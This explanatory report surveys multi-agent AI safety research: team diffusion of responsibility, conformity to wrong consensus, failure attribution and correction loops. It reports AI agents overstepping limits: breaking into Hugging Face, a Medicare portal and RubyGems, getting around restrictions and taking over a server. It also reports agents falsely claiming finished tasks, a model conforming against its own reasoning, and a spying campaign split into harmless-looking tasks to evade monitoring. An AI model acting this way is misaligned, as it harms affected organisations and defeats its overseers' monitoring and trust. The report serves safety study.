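Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility. A coder responsible for one part might never run the whole program, or might see it fail and consider that somebody else's problem. To check, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each run's transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed that it was failing patients, and whether any had tried to fix it.

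They then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups an intermediate behaviour explains. They started with the single agent's average lead over the team across all five models, then added the three behaviours to the calculation one at a time.

| What the calculation accounts for | Single agent's remaining lead on sepsis |
|---|---|
| The model only | 24.1 points |
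| Also whether any agent tested the whole program | 18.4 points |
| Also whether any agent noticed harm | 16.8 points |
| Also whether any agent tried to fix it | 3.9 points |

Testing the program, noticing the harm and trying to fix it account for 20.2 points, or 84 per cent, of single agents' 24.1-point lead over teams. Teams that did all three performed nearly as well as single agents that did the same.

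Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned runs to a team or a single agent, so they can conclude that the team arrangement lowered the score. They did not assign the behaviours, so their results don't prove that the missing tests and repairs caused the gap. A team that happened to understand the problem well might have tested more and also written a better program for other reasons.

The annotating model also had access to each program's final sensitivity, which could have influenced what it recorded as an attempted fix. Srinivasan and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring the model to quote the transcript for every behaviour it marked as present. The scoring probably favoured the teams, because a team received credit if any of its nine agents tested the program, while the single agent had to run the test itself.

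On the news task, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap, and that could be due to chance. The agents had to recommend 50 articles from a pool of 90, half of which were misinformation. Their goals were to keep misinformation below 5 per cent and reach 5 million views. The views goal was impossible because the 50 most popular articles had only about 4.3 million views between them. A full list could not meet the safety goal either, because only 45 articles were genuine and at least 10 per cent of the list would therefore be misinformation.

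Agents in the ordinary teams noticed harm in about 7 per cent of runs on this task, compared with 27 per cent on sepsis, so they rarely had a chance to fix or ignore it. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one on sepsis. Something else must therefore explain most of the news gap. In Shen and colleagues' earlier experiment, single agents mostly combined a language model with fixed rules, such as filtering out headlines written in capitals, while teams mostly relied on a language model alone. One possible explanation is that teams chose the riskier design at the start, which can happen without anyone ignoring a failure later.

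### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to make the teams as safe as single agents. Having coders, dedicated reviewers or the manager approve each part did not reliably work, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole program. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety also failed, and so did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

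A group chat produced mixed results. On sepsis, it raised the Mythos Preview team's score by 54 points, closing most of the gap with the single agent, but lowered the Opus 4.6 team's score by 3. Better communication may help some models to organise themselves, but an operator could not rely on that.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole program before dividing the work, and named one coder as safety lead. The lead could change any file, whoever had written it, and had to make sure that the finished program was safe.

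| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team: sepsis | Gain over the ordinary team: news |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |

Averaged across the five models, the safety lead accounted for most of the improvement on sepsis but hardly any on news. This fits the mediation analysis, because a lead makes it more likely that somebody tests and repairs the program, and those behaviours explained little of the gap on news. The specification seems to have made agents more cautious when they wrote their own parts, but it did not lead them to test more or notice more harm.

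On sepsis, the team with both remedies did better than the ordinary single agent. The remedies may have helped only by reminding the agents about safety, so Srinivasan and colleagues also tested a single agent whose instructions stressed its responsibility for the system's safety. The team's score fell between those of the two single agents, near the higher one. The remedies therefore made the team as safe as a single agent again, but not clearly safer.

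The approach also worked in the consultancy with Opus 4.1. Adding an ethics lead who had authority over the team but was outside the normal chain of command raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's. Adding a written specification raised the score further.

The formal papers also singled out a lone decider, but their focus was on who could be blamed for an outcome. A safety lead is useful in a more practical way, because it is responsible for running the whole program and has the access to repair it.

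### Neglect, obedience and the choice of goals

The teams' behaviour resembles diffusion of responsibility in people. But the manager had told each coder to write one part of the program, whereas the students who heard a seizure over an intercom had not been told to attend to something else. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that keeping to an assigned task can be sensible, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can also cause harm.

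The failed remedies offer some evidence about which explanation is right. If the coders left safety problems unfixed only because they were obeying a narrow scope, telling all of them to fix any safety problem, wherever it arose, should have helped. Naming one coder as lead worked much better, as it does in the volunteer's dilemma, where people hold back because somebody else might act. But obedience could still explain this result, because checking the whole program was the lead's assigned job, while the coders in the other version still had their own parts to finish.

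Under either explanation, the remedy for someone running such a team is to make safety somebody's task. The explanation matters more to developers, because if the agents were obeying their instructions, training them to follow instructions more strictly could widen the gap.

Agents' statements about responsibility may have little connection with what they do. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied pairs of agents, all running on Llama 3.3, that made risky decisions together. The way human pairs divided responsibility for the results predicted how far they compromised, but this was not true of the agent pairs.

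The experiments also measure whether a team sacrifices safety or cost when it cannot meet both goals. A program can catch every case of sepsis by treating everyone, at $4,000 per patient, and 31 per cent of the sepsis runs caught every case. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the correct one. That is reasonable when a missed case means death, but a real hospital with too few beds might harm other patients by treating everyone. In ordinary work, the gap between single agents and teams might be smaller because safety and cost conflict less often, or larger because nobody may have stated the safety goal.

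Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and Anthropic's fellowship programme supported their work. Other companies' models may respond differently to teamwork and to the remedies.

### When other agents agree on a wrong answer

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested models from three companies. Each model had to find an identification code by following three linked facts through a long log. The instructions also contained a wrong code, presented as a preliminary guess. Some versions also described AI auditors that did not exist. In these, the model read either that one named auditor would check its work, or that two or more auditors would do so and had already agreed on the wrong code.

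In 22,500 runs, the answers depended heavily on the model. On one set of background texts, GPT-5.4 gave the right code every time without auditors but only 23 per cent of the time when two auditors agreed on the wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell as low as 59 per cent. The auditors had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from conformity to a claim that others agreed, rather than from the bystander effect suggested by the paper's title. The closest parallel to a bystander is the single auditor, who could catch a mistake but had not expressed a view. Shehata and Li tested three models on three sets of texts, and adding this auditor changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98 to 25 per cent. Accuracy was usually lowest with two auditors and somewhat higher with three or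 five, although the mix of auditors changed along with their number.

GPT-5.4 often cited the evidence for the right code in its written reasoning and then gave the wrong one. A supervisor who read only the final answer in these cases would not learn that the model had found the right code.

Naming a safety lead addresses the problem of nobody checking, but not conformity, because a lead that conforms will approve whatever the other agents agree on. It might be safer for the lead to record its own judgement before it sees theirs.

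A larger team can also fail more often without any agent becoming less careful. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), a team succeeded only if every agent's final action was correct. With one model, each agent in a team of ten was right 96 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would be right about 66 per cent of the time (0.96¹⁰), close to the observed 69 per cent. The agents still made queries 96 per cent of the time, so they were not neglecting that step.

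With another model, Muse, the agents' query rate fell from 48 per cent in teams of two to 18 per cent in teams of ten. That looks more like diffusion of responsibility. But the share of Muse's responses in the required format also fell, from 44 to 13 per cent, so the model may simply have had trouble following the task in larger teams.

### Groups of two to a million

If conformity matters, a group's size might change its decisions. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), by Ariel Flint, Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues and later published in *PNAS*, examined this with a word-choosing game. Agents met in random pairs and each picked a word, earning a reward if they picked the same one. They remembered only their own recent meetings and did not know they belonged to a larger group.

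Quadir, of City St George's, University of London, reports that the researchers used four models and groups of two to a million agents. Groups sometimes exaggerated a preference that individual agents already had, developed one that no agent had alone, or reversed an individual preference. For example, Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay".

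Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became nearly certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tested a group of five could therefore miss what would happen with fifty. The study provides little direct evidence about safety. In it, "misalignment" means a mismatch between what agents choose alone and what they choose together, whether or not the result harms anyone, and no agent in the game has the job of preventing harm.

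*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly the majority's opinion influenced agents in groups of 20 to 500. This influence stayed about the same or grew slightly in larger groups, while the agents' own leanings tended to matter less. Larger groups are therefore unlikely to be better protected against a mistaken majority.

Discussion can also change moral judgements in very small groups. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Models rated how acceptable the act was, either alone or after discussing it with one or two copies of themselves. After discussion, they rated directly harming one person to benefit others as more acceptable, with the odds of a higher rating about 1.8 times as great. Ratings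 did not change significantly when the harm was caused indirectly, such as by flipping a switch.

Human groups shift in the same direction, and people disagree about which answer is right, so the shift is not clearly a decline in safety. But it is evidence against the idea that a group of agents will talk each other into being more cautious. If a hospital tested how one agent weighs a patient's interests against those of others, a group of three agents might weigh them differently.

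### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Some failures can happen without neglect or conformity. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, each unable to do something forbidden, may be able to do it together. The proof assumes only that the outcome requires two abilities. Suppose one hospital agent can read patient records but cannot send messages outside the hospital, and another can send messages but cannot read records. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can if they are able to pass text to each other.

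*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents that are safe on every possible input when they run alone. It also observes that a system of agents is itself a bigger agent. One can therefore ask whether the system is safe, just as one can for a single agent, but testing its agents separately cannot answer that question.

Attackers have already used this weakness. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a hacking group that used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the attack from the separate tasks. Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, also argues that copies of one model may go wrong together, and he thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July made one another's misconduct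 worse.

The proofs show that a system made of safe parts can be unsafe, but not how often this happens. Combining parts can also make a system safer, for example when any one of several independent checkers can stop a bad order.

The experiments do not show that teamwork made perfectly aligned agents misaligned, because it may have exposed weaknesses that each agent already had. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that studies of this kind define alignment in different ways, and that none establishes that its agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Whether teamwork caused the problem or exposed it, testing one agent alone would not have revealed how the team behaved.

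### Agents from different companies

In the hospital case, the triage agent and the pharmacy agent come from different companies. None of the experiments on safety behavior described here tested a team like this. Srinivasan and colleagues used the same model for every agent in a team, and Flint and colleagues name mixed groups as a next step. The closest evidence is about accuracy and coordination.

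Different models can catch each other's mistakes. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) found that teams combining models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified some illnesses that teams from a single company missed. On one set of cases, though, the mixed team did no better overall than the OpenAI team, because the other two models sometimes outvoted a correct OpenAI answer. Shehata and Li found that models resisted a wrong consensus better when the supposed auditors came from several companies than when they all came from the same company as the model. For the same reason, Anderson recommends monitoring a group of agents with a model from a different family.

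But teams that mix different models may coordinate less well. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams, five of them with models from different families. All six coordinated worse than single-model teams built from the same models, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The mixed teams typically did better on basic tasks, however. Mixing models therefore looks more promising for checking an answer than for work that needs close coordination, such as agreeing on what a dosing query must contain.

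Agents from different companies may also serve different interests. The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* had the same instructions about the overall goal, whereas the pharmacy company's agent might aim to answer as many queries as possible. *Worse Together* (2026) studied teams in which each agent served a different user and found that this could itself cause coordination problems. It warns that systems nobody designed as a team may have no team lead.

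The main obstacle to using a safety lead in the hospital is limited access to the agents. The lead in the experiment could open and change every file, but in the hospital, the software firm cannot inspect or rewrite the pharmacy company's agent. The hospital could appoint a lead with the power to block orders, and that lead might find the missing kidney test if it could read the patient's record, but it could not repair either agent.

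A written specification would be easier to share. The two companies could agree that every dosing query must include a recent kidney test result, and each could build that rule into its own agent. But in the experiments, a specification alone did not lead agents to test the combined system. So someone would still have to send a query from one company's agent to the other's and check the dose that came back.

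## How a failure is traced to the contributor that caused it

If a test query between the two hospital agents returns the wrong dose, the companies learn that the combination is faulty but not which agent to repair. To find out, they need attribution, which means identifying the contributor whose action caused an outcome. Attribution matters for repairs even when nobody deserves blame.

### From the wrong dose to a company

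To investigate the overdose, investigators would first need a record of what passed between the agents, including the query, the reply and the draft order. From this they would reconstruct the sequence of actions and work out what information each action relied on. They would then ask whether the patient would have been safe if one action had been different. Finally, they would link the agent that took that action to a person or company.

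Reconstructing a failure is harder than reading a log in order, because an agent can carry on after something goes wrong, whereas an ordinary program often stops there with an error message. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

An agent that makes a false statement may have inherited the mistake. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents looking for the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. Code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. The paper's method therefore checks at each handoff whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully. In the hospital, the kidney disease was in the records but not in the query, so the triage agent introduced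 the error and the pharmacy agent inherited it.

All this is easiest when one organisation runs every agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, sort deployments into three tiers by how much common governance the agents share. One organisation may govern them all, several may operate under agreed rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment with no central authority. Their main argument is that controls move further beyond the deploying organisation's reach at each tier. Applied to attribution, the tiers suggest these obstacles:

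| Step | One organisation | Several, with agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the messages | It can keep everything | Each keeps its own part and shares what the rules require | Some parties may keep nothing |
| Reconstruct the sequence | It can use one format and one clock | Formats and clocks have to match | Investigators may not know who took part |
| Change one step | It can rerun the whole system | Each can rerun only its own agent | The other agent may have changed or disappeared |
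| Link the agent to a company | It runs them all | The rules can require a register | The name on a message may be false |

The hospital's two agents fall between the last two columns, because their owners are known but haven't agreed on any rules about logs. Changing one step is probably the hardest part. The software firm could make its agent send a complete query, but only the pharmacy company can show how its own agent would have replied, and it may have updated that agent since.

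Language models can also answer the same request differently each time, so a single rerun is weak evidence. If complete queries led to a safe dose in 95 of 100 reruns and incomplete queries did in 20 of 100, the omission very probably mattered. Investigators would still have only a probability that it affected this particular patient's dose.

### The Who&When benchmark

Most research on automated attribution deals with the easiest case, in which a single log shows every agent's steps. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 teams of agents that had tried to answer practical questions, for example by searching the web.

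An error counts as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. Three experts divided the logs among themselves, and each marked between 15 and 30 per cent of their labels as uncertain. They discussed these cases until all three agreed, then checked each other's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure.

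The experts did not rerun the teams, so the labels record their judgement of what a correction would have achieved. Choosing the earliest error is also a convention. The bleed would not have happened if the query had been complete, if the pharmacy agent had asked for a kidney test, or if the nurse had opened the record. The rule selects the triage agent because it acted first. That may help an engineer, but it does not make the agent's developer the most blameworthy party.

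The definition has more trouble with the repair that the firm never shipped and the hospital would not have installed, because correcting either party's conduct alone would have changed nothing. Zhang and colleagues avoid this result by adjusting later actions "to ensure correctness". They thus treat the firm's failure to ship as decisive by assuming that the hospital would have installed the repair. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests extending the usual formulation to several agents, several steps or a chain of causes.

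Zhang and colleagues then asked the language model GPT-4o to find the errors. It named the responsible agent correctly 53.5 per cent of the time when given the whole log at once, which was the best method for that task. The best method for finding the exact step was to go through the log one step at a time and stop at the first mistake detected, but this worked in only 14.2 per cent of cases. Random guessing, averaged in the same way, would have found about 12 per cent of the steps. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on steps fell to nearly zero.

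The results were more useful across many failures. In the one team with many logs, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A hospital could use such a method to decide which agent to improve first, even though it could not trust the result for a single patient's case.

### How accurate attribution is now

Methods published in late 2026 do considerably better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces the wrong answer back through the steps that passed information along. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat a task without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selects steps that handoffs or repeated details connect to the final result,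 and gives a language model these steps with a short overview of the rest.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When, best of three methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, Who&When | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Luo and colleagues, Who&When, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, longer logs, with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The second row combines the scores that Liao and colleagues report separately for two groups of teams. Liao and colleagues used the old GPT-4o and did not tell it the correct answer to the team's task, whereas Luo and colleagues used a much newer model and did tell it. Comparisons between papers are rough. The published step scores for CHIEF, an earlier method, were 29.3 and 45.6 per cent on the two groups, but it scored at most 14 and 41 per cent when Luo and colleagues reran it with other models.

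The best methods identify the right agent about two times in three, but the exact step less than half the time. In the longer logs of the LongRCA benchmark, which average 156 steps, answers fell within five steps of the labelled error in only 36 per cent of cases.

Researchers can avoid relying on expert judgement by causing the failures themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 cases in which inserting an error into a successful run made it fail. The inserted error therefore mattered in each case, although *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these failures still have more than one acceptable answer.

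Inserted errors have a different weakness, which is that their wording seems to make them easier to detect. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scored each step by its wording alone, without comparing it with any other step. It found 95 and 100 per cent of the inserted errors in two of the benchmark's systems. GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, found 58.8 per cent in the second of these. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7 per cent of inserted errors but only 20 per cent of natural ones. A high score on inserted errors may therefore be weak evidence that a method can find real failures.

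When several agents are at fault, accuracy is lower still. Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 named the exact set of agents at fault in 20.7 per cent of conversations from the Aegis benchmark. On a score that gave partial credit, it did no better than a rule of blaming every agent in the conversation, which is much like the collective blame that Thompson rejected.

### Credit assignment in training

Developers face the same problem when they train agents as a team. Reinforcement learning adjusts each agent according to a score. If the only score is the team's, each agent's adjustment also depends on what the others did. Working out how much each agent contributed to the score is called credit assignment.

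A simple model shows why a team score is a poor signal. Suppose the score is the sum of *n* agents' contributions, which vary independently from run to run with a standard deviation of 1. One agent has an action that would raise the score by 1 on average. To detect this, the developer compares *m* runs with the action and *m* runs without it. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2*n*/*m*). For the effect to be twice as large as this error:

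1 = 2√(2*n*/*m*), which gives *m* = 8*n*

One agent working alone needs 8 runs of each kind, a team of three needs 24, and a team of a hundred needs 800. The action helps just as much in the large team, but variation among the other agents makes its effect harder to detect.

The difference reward removes much of this noise. It is the team's score minus the score the team would have had if this agent had acted by default, for example by sending a standard query:

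difference reward = *G*(this agent's action, others' actions) − *G*(default action, others' actions)

In the simple model, the other team members' contributions appear in both terms and cancel, so 8 runs of each kind are enough for a team of any size. The agent's own choice affects only the first term, so any choice that raises the agent's reward by a point also raises the team's score by a point.

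Each agent thus gets the full benefit of its own improvement, as if every party in Holmström's model paid for the whole harm. But nobody has to collect a surplus, because training rewards are only numbers and do not have to add up to a particular total.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the team's whole score among the agents. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score when agents join the team one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

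For example, a records agent finds kidney test results, a dosing agent uses them to set doses, and a checking agent blocks unsafe orders. The score is how many of 100 patients with kidney disease are protected from an overdose.

| Agents doing their jobs | Patients protected |
|---|---|
| None, or only the records agent, or only the dosing agent | 0 |
| The records and dosing agents | 80 |
| The checking agent, alone or with one other | 60 |
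| All three | 90 |

Without the records agent, the team protects 60 patients instead of 90, so that agent's difference reward is 30. The dosing agent's is also 30, and the checking agent's is 10. Of the six possible joining orders, the checking agent joins last in two, where it adds 10, and adds 60 in the other four, for an average of 43.3. The other two agents play equivalent roles and split the remaining 46.7 equally.

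| Agent | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 30 | 23.3 |
| Dosing | 30 | 23.3 |
| Checking | 10 | 43.3 |
| Total | 70 | 90 |

The checking agent gets the smallest difference reward because the team would protect only ten fewer patients if it stopped working today. Its Shapley value is the largest because that value also includes cases where another member of the team has failed, and in those cases the checking agent matters far more. Neither number measures fault, and nor does Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, since all three would be the same whether the agent's developer had been careful or lucky.

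Difference rewards can also undervalue backups. If two checking agents would each catch every bad order, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a difference reward of zero. Training would then do nothing to preserve either agent's checking until the other had stopped. The Shapley value would give each half the credit, but calculating it exactly requires scoring every possible combination of agents. For large teams, developers can estimate it by sampling some of the sequences in which agents could be added to the team.

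Both measures require knowing how the team would have done without a particular agent. A developer with a simulator can find this out, but the software firm cannot switch off or reset the pharmacy company's agent. The two companies are more likely to train their agents separately. The pharmacy company might reward its agent for answering each query correctly, and by that standard the agent did nothing wrong in the hospital.

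### From the agent to the responsible party

Once investigators have found the agent, they may still have several people to choose from. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, file storage and a shared chat server, and each had an owner who had set it up. In one case, someone other than the owner persuaded an agent to protect a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program altogether, without properly verifying that the secret was gone. (Elsewhere the paper describes the damage as the deletion of the owner's entire mail server.)

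The researchers could see who had asked for what, but this did not settle who was responsible. *Agents of Chaos* lists four parties who might be responsible: the person who made the request, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of the agent software and the provider of the language model. More generally, the paper asks whether responsibility belongs to the owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent, and it leaves the question open.

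The user triggered the agent's action, the owner could have limited what the agent was able to do, and the deploying organisation decided to run it where strangers could reach it. All three could be responsible on Thompson's criteria, but a message log shows little of what they knew or which alternatives they had.

Following the messages can even lead to the wrong person. In another case, an outsider got an agent to store a link to rules that the outsider could edit. The agent then passed the link to a second agent without being asked. If the second agent had followed those rules and done damage, the trail would have led first to that agent's owner, who had no part in writing the rules.

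*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) offers a simpler rule, the Downstream Principle. Under this principle, whoever accepts an output and acts on it is responsible for doing so, because they could have refused. An agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. Investigators could apply this rule without knowing how a supplier's model works. In the hospital, it would point towards the owner of the triage agent, because that agent accepted the pharmacy agent's dose.

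The rule works well when the recipient can judge what it receives, but the nurse could not do so. Burgess accepts that the balance of blame might shift if another party's agents operated under negligent policies. Investigators would then have to look upstream.

### Identifiers and shared logs

One proposed remedy is to give every agent an identifier that can be traced to a person or company. *Agents of Chaos* reviews several such proposals, including one by Chan and colleagues for shared protocols that tie each action to an agent or a human. It also notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology made agent identity a priority of a standards initiative it announced in February 2026.

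An identifier helps investigators find whom to ask about a failure, but it doesn't show who was in control or why the failure happened. It also has to be hard to forge. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* were vulnerable to people posing as their owners, because a displayed name is weak evidence of who is using it.

Logs help with the earlier steps, especially if they show what each agent received as well as what it sent. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes TraceElephant, a benchmark that includes this information for every step. Such a log would show whether the triage agent's input included the page about the kidney disease when it wrote the query. The software around the agent should create the log, since agents in *Agents of Chaos* sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

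Sharing complete logs would expose confidential information. The triage agent's log could contain the woman's entire medical record, most of which the pharmacy company doesn't need. A permanent identifier on every message would let anyone who collected the messages estimate how many patients a hospital treats and for which conditions. Logs can also reveal trade secrets, such as a company's system prompts and the reasoning its agent writes before acting.

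Errors are harder to find without the reasoning recorded in a system's logs. When Xu and Gao removed it from one system's logs, GPT-4.1's accuracy at finding deliberately inserted errors fell from 58.8 per cent to about 15 per cent. The loss might be smaller for failures that occur naturally, because much of the evidence for the inserted errors was in the reasoning.

Companies could limit what they reveal by sharing only the messages that passed between their agents. Both sides already have these, so comparing copies reveals little new to either. On three sets of failures, Guo and colleagues found that checking selected handoffs matched or beat checking all of them, while examining only 13 to 23 per cent as many. However, their method needed the full log to select the handoffs, so this does not show that handoffs alone are enough.

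In the hospital case, investigators could start with the query, which would show that the kidney disease was already missing from the output of the software firm's agent. They would then need only that agent's internal log. The pharmacy company could keep its agent's log confidential unless investigators wanted to know why that agent had not asked for a kidney test.

The firm might then be tempted to alter its log. To prevent this, the firm could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each entry as the agent worked. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text, and it would no longer match if anyone changed the entry. The outside body would not have to see medical records or system prompts. But it could not tell whether the firm had left something out from the start, and the firm would have to keep patients' data long enough for harms to be discovered.

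The companies would need to agree on all this before their agents exchanged a first query, because after an accident, the company whose log shows the mistake has the least reason to share it. Companies whose agents find each other through an open directory may have no such agreement.

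## How news of a failure reaches someone who can correct it

Finding out which agent caused an overdose prevents the next one only if the news reaches someone who can change that agent. This depends on a correction loop, in which someone notices the harm, learns whose system caused it, and tells that party, and that party has both the power and a reason to change the system.

### From the bedside to the company

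In the hospital, each step can fall to a different organisation. A doctor on the ward sees the bleeding but may not suspect a mistake, because blood thinners cause some bleeding even at the right dose. A hospital pharmacist who compared the dose with the woman's kidney tests would see that it was too high. The pharmacist would probably tell the software firm that sold the hospital its agent, and might not know that the pharmacy company's agent had set the dose. The software firm would have to pass the news on to the pharmacy company, which could then make its agent refuse queries without a kidney test. It might not want to, because refusals annoy customers.

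If each of the four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the loop corrects only 41 per cent of failures (0.8⁴). Every extra company that has to pass the news on lowers that figure, but extra parties raise it if each can start the loop by itself. If two hospitals independently report the same fault, the chance that at least one report leads to a repair rises to 65 per cent.

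Delay matters too. Suppose 50 hospitals use the two agents and each has one such overdose every 100 days on average. A repair that takes 84 days comes too late for 42 patients. Most of the hospitals will have seen one case or none, and could easily blame a careless nurse. The pattern becomes obvious only to someone who receives reports from many hospitals.

### Three failures in 2026

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally got into other organisations' computer systems. Public statements and documents show roughly how long news of three of these cases took to reach someone who could correct the failure.

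| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised activity | 11–13 July | 19 June | From 11 May, in the main attack |
| The affected organisation noticed | By 16 July | Not until OpenAI told it | By 12 May |
| OpenAI connected it to its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August | Date not public |
| The affected organisation learned whose agents they were | 20 July, from OpenAI | 11 September, from OpenAI | By 11 September, apparently from outside researchers |
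| Time from the activity to that news | 9 days | 84 days | About 4 months |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alarm at OpenAI led staff to investigate what looked like a separate problem. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies connected the two cases by comparing the evidence each held.

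OpenAI told Hugging Face that same day and the public on 21 July. The longer delay came earlier, inside the company. According to OpenAI's timeline, an internal team saw agents getting around their restrictions around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and responders traced the activity to a security test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

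OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize at the time that the agents' communication with one another was significant. It also concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The outside review did not cover most of those signals. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

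The Medicare case took longer partly because the affected agency did not notice the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. An OpenAI agent got into a portal for health statistics on 19 June, Australian time (the prime minister gave the date as 18 June). OpenAI's security team had recorded this by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September and said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

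The email went to an address where members of the public can report security weaknesses. Agency staff saw it about 36 hours later in a daily check, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Of the 88 days between the intrusion and the portal's closure, up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident. OpenAI sent the email 29 days after that, and the agency closed the portal five days later.

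OpenAI notified the Australian government by emailing a security address. This is an ordinary way to report a weakness in somebody else's software, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lists it among the company's preferred methods, but this email also had to report a break-in by OpenAI's own agent. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, said incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that OpenAI took "way too long".

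RubyGems, a public registry of software written in the Ruby language, noticed the attack on it almost at once. A member of its security team announced the attack on 12 May, and the registry suspended new sign-ups for four days to protect itself, but it could not ask the source to stop. Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio* reports that the agents' activity resumed when sign-ups reopened and lasted until 18 June.

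On 11 September, researchers published evidence linking the attack to OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* reports that they also notified the company. In *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey report that OpenAI confirmed its agents had used RubyGems, but said they did so only "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information".

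Other parts of the story remain allegations. The researchers said that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that they based this on conversations with people in the RubyGems community. They also said that the agents had tried to steal users' access keys. RubyGems found no evidence that anyone had used the weakness involved, but the researchers could not rule it out entirely, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*.

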